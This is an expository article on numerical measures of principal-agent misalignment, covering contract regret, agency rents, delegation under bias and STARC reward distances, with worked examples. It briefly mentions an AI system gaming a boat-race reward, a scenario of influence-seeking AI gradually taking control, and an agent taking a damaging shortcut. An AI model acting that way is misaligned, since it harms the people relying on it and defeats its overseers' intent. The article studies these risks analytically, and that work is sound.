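# Quantitative measures of principal-agent misalignment: regret, incentive slack and robustness

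## What gap is being measured?

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. Shareholders rely on a company's managers in this way, as a website owner does on a freelance designer and a user does on an AI system. The agent may have different goals from the principal, know things the principal does not, or be less capable than the principal supposed. Economists and computer scientists have developed several numerical measures of the resulting gap, and researchers on AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to act as people intend, have borrowed some of them.

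The measures fall into four families. Principal's regret is the payoff the principal would have had under a stated benchmark minus the payoff it got. Incentive slack is the margin by which the agent prefers the intended action to its best alternative, and it is negative when the agent would rather deviate. When several agents interact, worst-equilibrium welfare is the lowest total payoff over all combinations of behaviour from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Robustness measures describe how wrong the analyst's model of the agent can be before a conclusion fails.

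In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service and delegate some decisions to them. They expected each side to pursue its own interest, and they divided the resulting "agency costs" into three parts. The first is the principal's spending on monitoring. The second is the agent's spending on bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not do certain harmful things or that the principal will be compensated if it does. The third is the residual loss, which is the dollar equivalent of the welfare the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. Jensen and Meckling studied managers who run companies partly owned by others, but they thought the problem arose in all cooperative effort, including the co-authoring of their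 paper.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) extended the analogy to AI by comparing a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, to a contract. They argued that designers fail to write complete reward functions for much the same reasons that lawyers fail to write complete contracts. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets and never finished the race. They also noted that a human agent arrives with its own preferences, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer, so with AI a conflict of interest appears only once the stated reward diverges from the designer's real aim. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) adds an information problem, since an organisation that adopts a ready-trained language model cannot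 tell beforehand how well aligned it is.

### The hidden-action model

Most of the formal work starts from a model with one principal and one agent, in which the principal observes the result but not the action behind it. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) trace the difficulty to this hidden action combined with the fact that the agent bears the cost of the work while the principal enjoys the reward. Economists call this combination moral hazard.

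The principal first offers a contract, which specifies what the agent will receive for each observable outcome. The agent then chooses an action, chance produces an outcome, and the principal collects the reward and pays what the contract prescribes. For any given action, let c be its cost to the agent, R the principal's expected reward, and T the expected payment to the agent. The agent's payoff is T − c and the principal's is R − T. These add up to R − c, which doesn't depend on the payment. A contract therefore affects the total only by changing which action the agent picks; otherwise it just divides the total between the two. This assumes that both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care about expected amounts and not about how widely the amounts vary.

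An arrangement is incentive compatible when the intended action is the best one for the agent. Payments are also subject to limited liability, which means they cannot be negative, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the agent. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, treats this as essential because, unless the agent dislikes risk, the problem has a trivial solution without it. By convention, when two actions are equally good for the agent, the agent takes the one the principal prefers.

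### A worker with three options

For example, a principal hires a worker for a project worth 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The worker can idle, or make a low or high effort. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pays the worker t if it did and nothing otherwise.

| Action | Cost to the worker | Chance of success | Reward minus cost | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
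| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low effort | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4t − 0.05 |
| High effort | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.8t − 0.25 |

The largest entry in the fourth column is 0.55, for high effort. This is the first-best, the surplus if the agent chose the action that maximises reward minus cost.

The worker prefers low effort to idling once the bonus t exceeds 0.125, and switches to high effort when 0.8t − 0.25 ≥ 0.4t − 0.05, or t ≥ 0.5. The principal keeps 1 − t after a success, so its expected payoff under low effort is 0.4(1 − t), which falls from 0.35 at t = 0.125 towards 0.20 as t approaches 0.5. At t = 0.5 the worker switches to high effort, and the principal's payoff jumps to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. This is the most the principal can get, because a higher bonus would cost it more without changing the worker's effort. Paying the worker after a failure would also reduce the principal's payoff, since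 failure is likelier under low effort and the bonus for success would have to rise to compensate. The worker is left with 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

The tie-breaking convention matters a good deal at t = 0.5, where low effort and high effort both give the worker 0.15. If the worker chose low effort, the principal would get 0.20, half of what the convention predicts. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, defend the convention by arguing that a small change in the contract would make the worker strictly prefer high effort. In the example, a bonus of 0.51 does this and reduces the principal's payoff only to 0.392. This defence assumes that the worker notices and acts on very small differences in payoff. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, drop that assumption and let the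 agent take any action that is nearly best for it.

The principal gets 0.40 rather than 0.55 because effort is hidden and the worker cannot be made to pay for failure. Hidden effort alone would not cause this loss of 0.15. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a standard remedy for an agent with private information, which is to sell it the project. Here, the worker would pay the principal 0.55 at the outset and keep the entire reward. Before subtracting that price, high effort yields the worker 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, low effort yields 0.35 and idling yields nothing. The worker would therefore choose high effort and break even on average, and the principal would have its 0.55. But the project fails one time in five, which would leave the worker having paid 0.55 for nothing, and limited liability rules that out.

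### Preferences, behaviour and payoff

People use the word "misalignment" for at least three things. A preference gap means that the agent ranks the possibilities differently from the principal. A behaviour gap means that the agent does something other than what the principal intended. A payoff loss means that the principal gets less than some benchmark, which for now is the first-best of 0.55. The three often occur together, as they did in the boat race, but variations on the worker example show that any of them can occur alone.

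Suppose first that the principal can now see effort, and pays 0.25 for high effort and nothing otherwise. The worker dislikes effort as much as before and doesn't care about the project, so the only gap is between its preferences and the principal's. The worker breaks even by working hard and resolves the tie in the principal's favour, so the principal gets 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

Suppose instead that the worker wants exactly what the principal wants, which is reward minus the cost of effort, and that the principal covers that cost. The worker also has a second method of making a high effort, with the same cost and chance of success as the first. The principal had the first method in mind, but the worker uses the second. The worker's behaviour differs from what the principal intended, but their preferences don't conflict and nothing is lost. A test that scores an AI system by its agreement with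 a reference answer would still count this as a failure.

A payoff loss can occur alone when the worker shares the principal's aim and uses the intended method but is less skilled, so that high effort succeeds with probability 0.7. High effort is still the best choice (0.45 against 0.35), and the worker makes it, but the principal gets 0.10 less than it expected. Because the loss comes from the worker's lack of skill, no change to the worker's incentives would recover it.

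Mixed cases are more common. A worker who shares the principal's aim but wrongly believes that low effort succeeds with probability 0.8 will choose low effort, causing the principal a loss of 0.20. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that, in economics, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, because the information each side holds also matters. He thinks AI differs in that an incompletely specified objective can create the problem by itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people. This definition is reasonable for a preference gap but a poor guide to losses. Under it, the worker whose effort the principal can see is misaligned and the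 misinformed worker is not, although only the misinformed worker causes the principal a loss.

Under the original contract, with hidden effort and t = 0.5, the worker does exactly what the principal wants, even though their preferences differ and the principal gets 0.15 less than the first-best. On a strict reading of Jensen and Meckling's definition, the residual loss is zero because the agent's decision does not diverge from the best one. The 0.15 is an agency rent, which is pay beyond what the agent needs to cover its costs. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum post written with Tom Davidson, considers rents as a measure of the harm misaligned AI might do and finds them too narrow. An employee who works diligently, buys a gun with the wages and later shoots the employer has done enormous harm that rent does not include. All the numbers in the worker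 example have the same limit, because they cover only the delegated task and not what the worker does afterwards.

### What a measure has to settle

An analyst who measures payoff loss still has to decide whose payoff counts. *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) divides the first-best surplus by the total surplus under the contract that is best for the principal. In the worker example, this ratio is 0.55/0.55 = 1, so moral hazard causes no loss by this measure. The principal's own ratio is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375. Both ratios are correct, and they differ because the worker receives the other 0.15, which counts toward total surplus but not toward the principal's payoff.

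Total surplus does fall when the rent becomes too expensive. If the cost of high effort rises to 0.35, high effort still produces the larger surplus, 0.45 against 0.35, but the worker now needs t = 0.75 to choose it, which would leave the principal only 0.20. The principal therefore pays 0.125, accepts low effort and keeps 0.35. Total surplus is then 0.35 instead of a possible 0.45, so the ratio of best possible to actual surplus is about 1.29. In the general mechanism that Balmaceda and colleagues identify, the principal forgoes a socially better action when the gain from it is smaller than the extra rent the principal would have to pay.

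A measure can also describe one case or a whole class of cases. Under some regularity conditions, which the worker example meets, Balmaceda and colleagues prove that the worst possible ratio equals the number of effort levels. They also prove a second limit of 1 + ln r, where r is the chance of the best outcome under the highest effort divided by its chance under the lowest. Idling counts as refusing the job, so the worker has two effort levels and r = 0.8/0.4 = 2, which makes the two limits 2 and about 1.69. The actual ratio was 1, or 1.29 with the costlier effort.

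Gaps like this between the bound and a particular case are common. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) reports that first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, always achieve at least 63.2% of the best possible welfare in equilibrium, and all of it when every bidder draws its value from the same distribution. A worst-case figure is a guarantee rather than a forecast. An average would be closer to a forecast, but calculating it requires knowing how likely each case is, and often nobody does.

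The gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio. A difference depends on the units: if payoffs in the worker example are counted in hundredths, the principal's shortfall of 0.15 becomes 15, while the ratio stays at 1.375. Dütting and colleagues warn that principal's regret is additive, so a figure for it means little without the range of the underlying payoffs. A ratio depends instead on where zero lies. If the principal also has a guaranteed income of 10 from elsewhere, the difference remains 0.15, but the ratio falls from 1.375 to 10.55/10.40, or about 1.01.

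Units cause more trouble when the payoffs are utilities rather than sums of money, because multiplying a utility function by any positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. At t = 0.6 the worker gets 0.23 from high effort and 0.19 from low effort, a margin of 0.04. Multiplying the worker's utility by ten raises the margin to 0.4, but the worker still chooses high effort and still switches at t = 0.5, so we can't tell from its choices which scale is right. Adding the two parties' payoffs also becomes meaningless. With the worker's utility on the larger scale, each unit of money paid to the worker takes 1 from the principal and adds 10 to the worker, so a bigger bonus seems to create surplus when it only transfers money.

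Contract theory mostly avoids the problem of choosing a scale by counting everything in money, as Jensen and Meckling did with their dollar equivalent. Bacchiocchi and colleagues restrict all rewards and costs to the range from 0 to 1, so an agent that falls short of its best action by 0.05 has made an error of definite size. For an AI system whose reward function nobody has expressed in money, the analyst must choose a scale, and a difference of 0.15 on one scale cannot be compared with 0.15 on another without a justified common unit.

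## How much does the principal lose, and compared with what?

The principal's regret depends on the benchmark, so the same outcome can give different figures. Suppose the principal in the worker example pays a bonus of t = 0.6. The worker exerts high effort, and the principal gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. With a perfectly aligned worker, it would have got the first-best payoff of 0.55, so its regret is 0.23. With the best contract, it would have got 0.40, so its regret is 0.08. With no worker, it would have got nothing, so its regret is −0.32, meaning that it gained by delegating.

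For a principal that hires many workers in succession, a fourth benchmark is the single contract that would have earned the most over the whole period. A principal that offered 0.6 on 40 of 100 projects and 0.5 on the rest would fall short of this benchmark by 40 × 0.08 = 3.2.

### A perfectly aligned agent

*Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) describes the first-best as the profit of a principal that can see the agent's action, and pays the agent its cost if and only if it takes the action the principal wants. An agent that shared the principal's aims and asked only for its costs would deliver the same amount. Write S for the first-best and, as before, R for the expected reward, T for the expected payment and c for the agent's cost. The principal's regret is then

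S − (R − T) = [S − (R − c)] + (T − c).

The part in square brackets is forgone surplus, which nobody receives because the agent took a less valuable action. The rest, T − c, is the agent's rent. The table gives the split for several bonuses in the worker example.

| Bonus t | Worker's effort | Principal's payoff | Regret against first-best | Agency rent | Forgone surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
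| 0.125 | Low | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | Low | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | High | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.6 | High | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |

The principal's loss is all rent at t = 0.5 and all forgone surplus at t = 0.125. The principal prefers t = 0.5 because the 0.20 in surplus it recovers exceeds the 0.15 in rent it gives up.

This benchmark holds the agent's skill fixed, so regret against it excludes the principal's loss from having a less capable agent. The principal whose well-meaning worker was less skilled than expected therefore had zero regret.

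### Agency rents and AI risk

The difference between rent and forgone surplus matters in a dispute about how much harm misaligned AI could do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a gradual catastrophe in which machine learning makes society far better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit, than what people want. Meanwhile, influence-seeking systems spread, and people eventually lose control. Robin Hanson, an economist, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a claim about agency problems and that he knew of nothing in the large academic literature on them to support it.

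Hanson distinguished agency rents from "agency failure", in which the principal gets less of what it wants even if the agent earns nothing extra. He thought it plausible that both would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. On his reading, Christiano expected them to grow so much faster that people would end up worse off than before. But economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and typically find modest rents and failures. Hanson also doubted that a hypothetical twelve-year-old monarch would, on average, be worse off with cleverer advisers. He thought those who believe AI is different should have to argue for it.

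*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* reports that Christiano denied his scenario needed unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer. People would still be better off in absolute terms unless a conflict followed, but their share of influence over the future would shrink. The size of the rents doesn't measure the main loss, which would come later from what the AI systems did with their earnings.

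Davidson and his co-author think rents are a better measure of accidents, in which an AI system does catastrophic harm while carrying out the task itself, because the principal's losses would be enormous and so the rents would be too. But large losses don't imply large rents. Suppose the worker discovers a shortcut that costs it nothing and succeeds with probability 0.8, but does unforeseen damage that reduces the principal's payoff by 5. At t = 0.5 the worker gets 0.40 from the shortcut and 0.15 from honest effort, so it takes the shortcut. The principal ends up with 0.40 − 5 = −4.60, which is 5.15 below the first-best. Of this loss, 4.75 is forgone surplus and only 0.40 is rent, which would stay the same however large the damage was.

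We therefore can't infer much about accidents from evidence that rents are usually modest. Hanson's argument also covers agency failure, so the example alone does not refute it, but it does show where his evidence is thin. Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out the shortcut. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom Davidson and his co-author consulted, said that a model without this assumption is easy to write down, and that economists may neglect such models because the harmful outcome follows so immediately. Hanson objected in the comments that economists would have had every reason to model unawareness if it explained a large share of real agency problems. His objection is fair for ordinary employment, where principals have long experience of what agents can do, but it is much weaker for a new kind of agent.

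Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all, since competing agents ought to bid them away. In the worker example, the rent persists because of limited liability. A rival worker with the same skills might offer to accept a bonus of 0.4, but at that bonus the rival would get 0.11 from low effort and 0.07 from high effort. The rival would choose low effort, leaving the principal with 0.24 instead of 0.40. The principal should therefore refuse the offer, so competition between identical workers leaves the rent at 0.15. The rent would disappear if workers could bid by paying for the job in advance.

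### The best available contract

No contract would have brought the principal the full 0.55, so the first-best is a harsh standard for judging the contract it chose. Even the best contract loses 0.15 of the 0.23 regret at t = 0.6. The principal lost the other 0.08 by mistakenly offering too much.

The unavoidable part of the loss can be expressed as a ratio, the first-best divided by the principal's payoff under the best contract. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) calls this the "welfare-utility gap" and interprets it as a measure of how well the principal's interests align with those of a social planner. Balmaceda and colleagues bound a different ratio, which has total surplus in the denominator. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves that the welfare-utility gap is at most n when there is one agent with n possible actions.

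The proof uses linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share α of the reward. As α rises from 0 to 1, the agent moves to costlier and more productive actions. At α = 1 it keeps the whole reward, so it chooses the action with the largest surplus. At the share where it switches from one action to the next, it is indifferent between them, so α times the extra reward equals the extra cost. The switch therefore adds a surplus of (1 − α) times the extra reward. The principal's payoff at that share is (1 − α) times the new action's whole reward, which is at least as much. These additions and the surplus from the agent's costless starting action sum to the first-best. The sum has at most n terms, so at least one term is at least 1/n of the first-best, and the principal can get that much by offering the corresponding share.

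In the worker example, idling produces no surplus, the switch to low effort adds 0.35 and the switch to high effort adds 0.20. The argument guarantees the principal at least half of the total 0.55, or 0.275, and the principal gets 0.40. The principal's share can be much smaller, as with a project worth 1 and three actions that succeed with probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 1, at costs to the agent of 0, 0.081 and 0.972. The principal needs bonuses of 0, 0.9 and 0.99 to induce them, and its payoff is 0.01 every time. The first-best surplus is 1 − 0.972 = 0.028, which is 2.8 times the principal's payoff.

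This example needs rewards that differ by a factor of a hundred. Dütting and colleagues report that the worst ratio grows only logarithmically with the spread between the highest and lowest expected reward, and also with the same spread in costs. Linear contracts therefore perform badly only when the agent has many actions and both spreads are large.

The bound depends on the assumptions of the hidden-action model, including risk neutrality and an agent that picks exactly its best action and resolves ties in the principal's favour. Other assumptions give better guarantees:

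- An agent that can carry out any combination of m tasks has 2^m actions, which would make the bound useless. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, prove that the ratio is at most m if two sets of tasks never yield more together than the sum of what they yield separately.
- *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that the ratio stays below a constant if the principal is sufficiently uncertain about the agent's costs.
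- *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) obtains a constant by letting the agent forgo a small gain. If the agent takes the intended action even when it could do better by up to δ, a linear contract secures a share of the first-best that depends only on δ.

The last of these guarantees holds only if the agent errs in the principal's favour.

### The best fixed contract in hindsight

A principal that doesn't know the agent's options, costs and chances of success has to experiment to find the best contract. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal that offers a contract to a new agent in each of T rounds and sees only the outcomes. The agents may differ in ways the principal cannot observe. Regret is what the best fixed contract would have earned in expectation over all T rounds, minus what the principal's contracts earned.

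For problems with m possible outcomes, Zhu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than √m · T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also state that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth than T^(1 − 1/(m+2)). The algorithm's exponent is below 1, so its average regret per round approaches zero as T grows, but both exponents approach 1 as m increases.

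*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) closes the gap between these bounds with a rate of T^(m/(m+1)) for any fixed number of outcomes m, again apart from logarithmic factors. This exponent matches the earlier lower bound by Zhu and colleagues once outcomes are counted the same way. The older proof counts m outcomes and then adds a null outcome, so a problem with two outcomes in all has m = 1 in its formula, and both formulas give T^(2/3). Using m = 2 in the older formula would give T^(3/4). Ai and colleagues also found a more serious error in the older proof, which fails to add up the agent's losses across different payments when there are more than two outcomes. Their own proof still arrives at the same exponent.

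Learning is slow partly because a small change in the contract can make the principal's payoff jump. In the worker example, a bonus of 0.49 earns 0.204 and a bonus of 0.50 earns 0.40, so a principal that tries a contract very close to the best one may not discover that a better one is nearby. Zhu and colleagues show that the principal never loses much by moving every payment a small step towards the full value of the outcome. For example, raising the bonus from 0.50 to 0.51 costs only 0.008. Their algorithm chooses its trial contracts so that at least one lies in such a safe direction from every possible contract.

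The number of outcomes matters because each one adds a payment to adjust. Adding the same amount to every payment leaves the agent's choice unchanged, so m payments give m − 1 differences that affect incentives. To look for an improvement of size ε, the principal has to divide the range of each difference into about 1/ε intervals, which makes (1/ε)^(m−1) regions. Ai and colleagues construct problems in which the improvement could be in any region, and contracts in the other regions provide no information about it. Because outcomes are random, detecting an improvement of size ε takes about 1/ε² rounds in the right region. Searching all the regions therefore takes about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds. The table sets ε to 0.1 and ignores constants, so the last column shows only how fast the requirement grows.

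| Outcomes in all | Exponent in the older upper bound | Exact exponent | Rounds until average regret is about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 100 billion |

A firm that replaces a pass-or-fail assessment with a ten-point scale can write better contracts in principle, but in the worst case it may never have enough data to find them.

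Simpler problems are easier to learn. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) considers agents that have only two actions and differ in one respect, and obtains regret bounds that do not depend on the number of outcomes. Zhu and colleagues show that when the principal uses only linear contracts, regret also grows as T^(2/3) regardless of the number of outcomes. But the benchmark is then the best linear contract, which may earn as little as 1/n as much as the best contract of any kind. A principal can therefore have low regret because its benchmark is poor. Even in the worker example, where the best contract is linear, a principal that settled on t = 0.5 would have no further regret in hindsight but would still earn 0.15 less than the first-best on every project.

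### Deciding without the agent

In the worker example, a principal that refused to delegate lost its whole payoff, because it had no other way to carry out the project. Often the principal could act by itself but knows less than the agent. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in 1982. The principal's best action equals the state θ, a number that only the agent observes. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses a version in which an action a gives the principal −(a − θ)² and the agent −(a − (θ + b))². The agent's best action is therefore always higher than the principal's by b, the agent's bias. Let θ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let b = 0.2.

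If the principal delegates, the agent chooses θ + 0.2 and the principal loses 0.2² = 0.04 every time. If the principal decides with no information, its best choice is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083.

The principal could also ask for advice and then decide for itself. It cannot take precise advice at face value, since the agent would report a number 0.2 too high, but the agent can credibly send a coarse message. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives thresholds that allow at most two distinct messages when b is at least 1/12 and less than 1/4. By the formula in *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), the boundary between "low" and "high" is at θ = 0.1. The principal chooses the middle of the range it is told, which is 0.05 for "low" and 0.55 for "high". An agent that observes 0.1 wants 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both choices,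 so it is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers to say "low" when θ is below 0.1 and "high" when θ is above it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the principal's expected loss as the sum of the cubed lengths of the ranges divided by 12, which here is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061.

Delegation is therefore the best of the three. Its regret is 0.04 against a perfectly aligned agent, about −0.021 against taking advice and about −0.043 against deciding with no information. At any bias that permits exactly two messages, the loss from advice is b² + 1/48, which is 1/48 more than the loss from delegation. Delegation remains better than deciding with no information until its loss, b², exceeds 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289.

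Advice can also turn out worse than 0.061. As *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out, advice always has another equilibrium, in which the agent's message is uninformative and the principal ignores it, whereas delegation has only one. But real advisers may reveal more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* tests language models as advisers in the same game, using the most informative equilibrium as the benchmark for whether a model reveals more than a strategic adviser would.

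All of this assumes that the principal knows the bias. If b were equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, it would still average 0.2, but the expected loss from delegation would be 0.4²/2 = 0.08. That is twice the loss when b is certain to be 0.2, and hardly better than having no information.

### One decision or every decision

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider that assumption unrealistic for AI systems. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, they ask when a principal should delegate to an agent despite being uncertain about its values and beliefs. Besides value alignment, they consider the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which decision problems it has access to).

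In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that the box does not contain. If he shared Alice's values, he would open the box unless he learned that it did not contain 8, and Alice would get about 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, with equal probability, so he opens some boxes he should leave shut and leaves shut some he should open. Alice then gets about 1.92. Bob's information raises her average payoff by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she does better deciding for herself. A slightly smaller misalignment or slightly better information could reverse the result.

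Greater reach can have the same effect as greater accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two more. Each faces one of their available boxes at random. Alice's boxes are worth 2, 0 and 0 on average under the best decision, so she expects 0.67. Bob's additional boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob charged her a fee of 1. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent trying to hurt her could still be worth using if its worst option were better for her than her own best one. They also warn that greater reach can do harm by giving the agent access to much worse options.

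These figures are plain expected payoffs. When principal and agent face the same gambles, Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected losses from wrong decisions, which gives the same ranking as expected payoff. When the gambles differ, they also subtract the gains from right decisions. A missed gain then counts twice, as a loss and as an absent gain, while a loss from an accepted gamble counts once. Their score can therefore favour an agent that brings the principal less on average, so expected payoff is the safer criterion.

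Delegating every possible decision requires much more. If principal and agent share values, the principal should be willing to do so exactly when it totally trusts the agent, according to a theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues that Herrmann and colleagues restate. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal expects it to be at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the values of principal and agent may differ, the principal would also have to rank all the available acts as the agent does if it learned what the agent believes and wants.

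A single disagreement is enough to break this condition, because there is some possible decision in which it changes the choice. The agent with a bias of 0.2 was worth delegating to when the principal did not know the state. Suppose instead that the decision is between two automatic rules, one that sets the action equal to the state and one that sets it 0.2 higher. The principal would pick the first rule and lose nothing. If the agent decided, it would pick the second, and the principal would lose 0.04.

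Disagreement about facts has the same effect. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price it does not yet know. The agent shares the principal's values and puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the agent's estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. The principal should therefore let the agent decide, whatever the price. At a price of 0.5 the agent always decides correctly, and at 0.9 it refuses the bet, as the principal would have done alone. But if the bet at 0.9 is void unless the agent's estimate is 60%, the principal would accept it, expecting to win 0.1 whenever the bet stands. The agent would still refuse, so the principal would lose by delegating.

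## Does the distance between two objectives predict the loss?

Every regret figure so far depends on knowing how the agent behaves. Before an AI system acts, the analyst may know only the objective that its developers plan to train it on, and may want to know how much the principal could lose as a result of that objective. One approach is to measure the distance between the agent's objective and the principal's, and use it to set an upper limit on the principal's regret.

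A reward function expresses an objective by assigning a number to each step, based on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it reached. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state, possibly at random. Its expected return is the total reward it earns on average, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Here, the true reward is the principal's reward function and the proxy is the agent's. Developers often learn the proxy from people's choices, which introduces its own errors.

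### Differences that don't matter

Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, does not reliably predict the loss. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions whose true rewards are (0, 1, 2). The proxy (0, 10, 20) is about 20 away from the true reward but ranks every policy in the same order. The rewards (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01, 0) are less than 0.03 apart but rank the actions in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore removes every difference that cannot affect the ranking of policies, and only then measures distance.

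Scale is one such difference, and potential shaping is another. Shaping assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step γ times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. For example, if γ is 0.9 and one room has a potential of 10 while everywhere else has 0, a robot earns an extra 9 for entering the room and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves at the next step, its total discounted gain is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays forever, it loses 1 at every step, and these discounted losses add up to 9, which cancels the gain from entering. In general, the shaping terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so shaping does not change how policies rank against each other.

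The ranking also stays the same if we change how an action's reward depends on the state it leads to, as long as the average reward is unchanged. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 4 in one and 0 in the other is equivalent to a reward of 2 in both. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value. Skalse and colleagues call these changes redistribution. They cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of positive rescaling, shaping and redistribution.

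### Building the distance

STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances that share the same three steps. The analyst replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all functions differing only by shaping and redistribution, divides it by its size to remove scale, and measures the distance between the results. One way to get the standard version is to fix some policy, such as acting at random, and calculate V(s), its expected return from each state s. The standardised reward for action a in state s is then the average, over the states s′ that the action may lead to, of

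R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

The three-action example has only one state, so if the fixed policy takes all the actions equally often, the formula reduces to subtracting the average reward. The true reward (0, 1, 2) becomes (−1, 0, 1), and the proxy (0, 2, 1) becomes (−1, 1, 0). Dividing each by its length, √2, gives about (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0), which are 1 apart. Halving this puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proxy is 0.5 from the true reward. The table compares it with some other proxies.

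| Proxy | Euclidean distance | Standardised distance | Share of range lost by optimising the proxy | Worst-case share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10, 20) | 20.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that optimises (0, 2, 1) takes the second action, so the principal gets 1 instead of 2 and loses half of the attainable range. An agent that optimises (1, 0, 2) takes the best action, so the principal loses nothing, even though this proxy is also 0.5 from the true reward. The standardised distance therefore doesn't determine the loss from full optimisation. It is more closely related to the last column, which gives the largest loss from switching to a policy that scores at least as high on the proxy. Under (0, 2, 1), for instance, the agent might switch from the third action to an even mixture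 of the first two. Both policies score 1 on the proxy, but the principal's payoff falls from 2 to 0.5, which is three-quarters of the range.

### What the bounds guarantee

Write J for expected return under the true reward and d for the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d,

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can achieve. They also prove that for at least one such pair of policies the loss is no smaller than L × (J_max − J_min) × d. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and on the version of STARC, but not on the two reward functions. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

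The proofs show that U and L exist but do not give general values for them. For a single choice among three actions and the halved distance used above, a direct calculation gives L = 1 and U = 4/√3, or about 2.31. If the distance is 0.1, the worst-case loss is between 10% and 23% of the range. At distances above about 0.43, the upper bound exceeds the whole range, so it no longer limits the loss.

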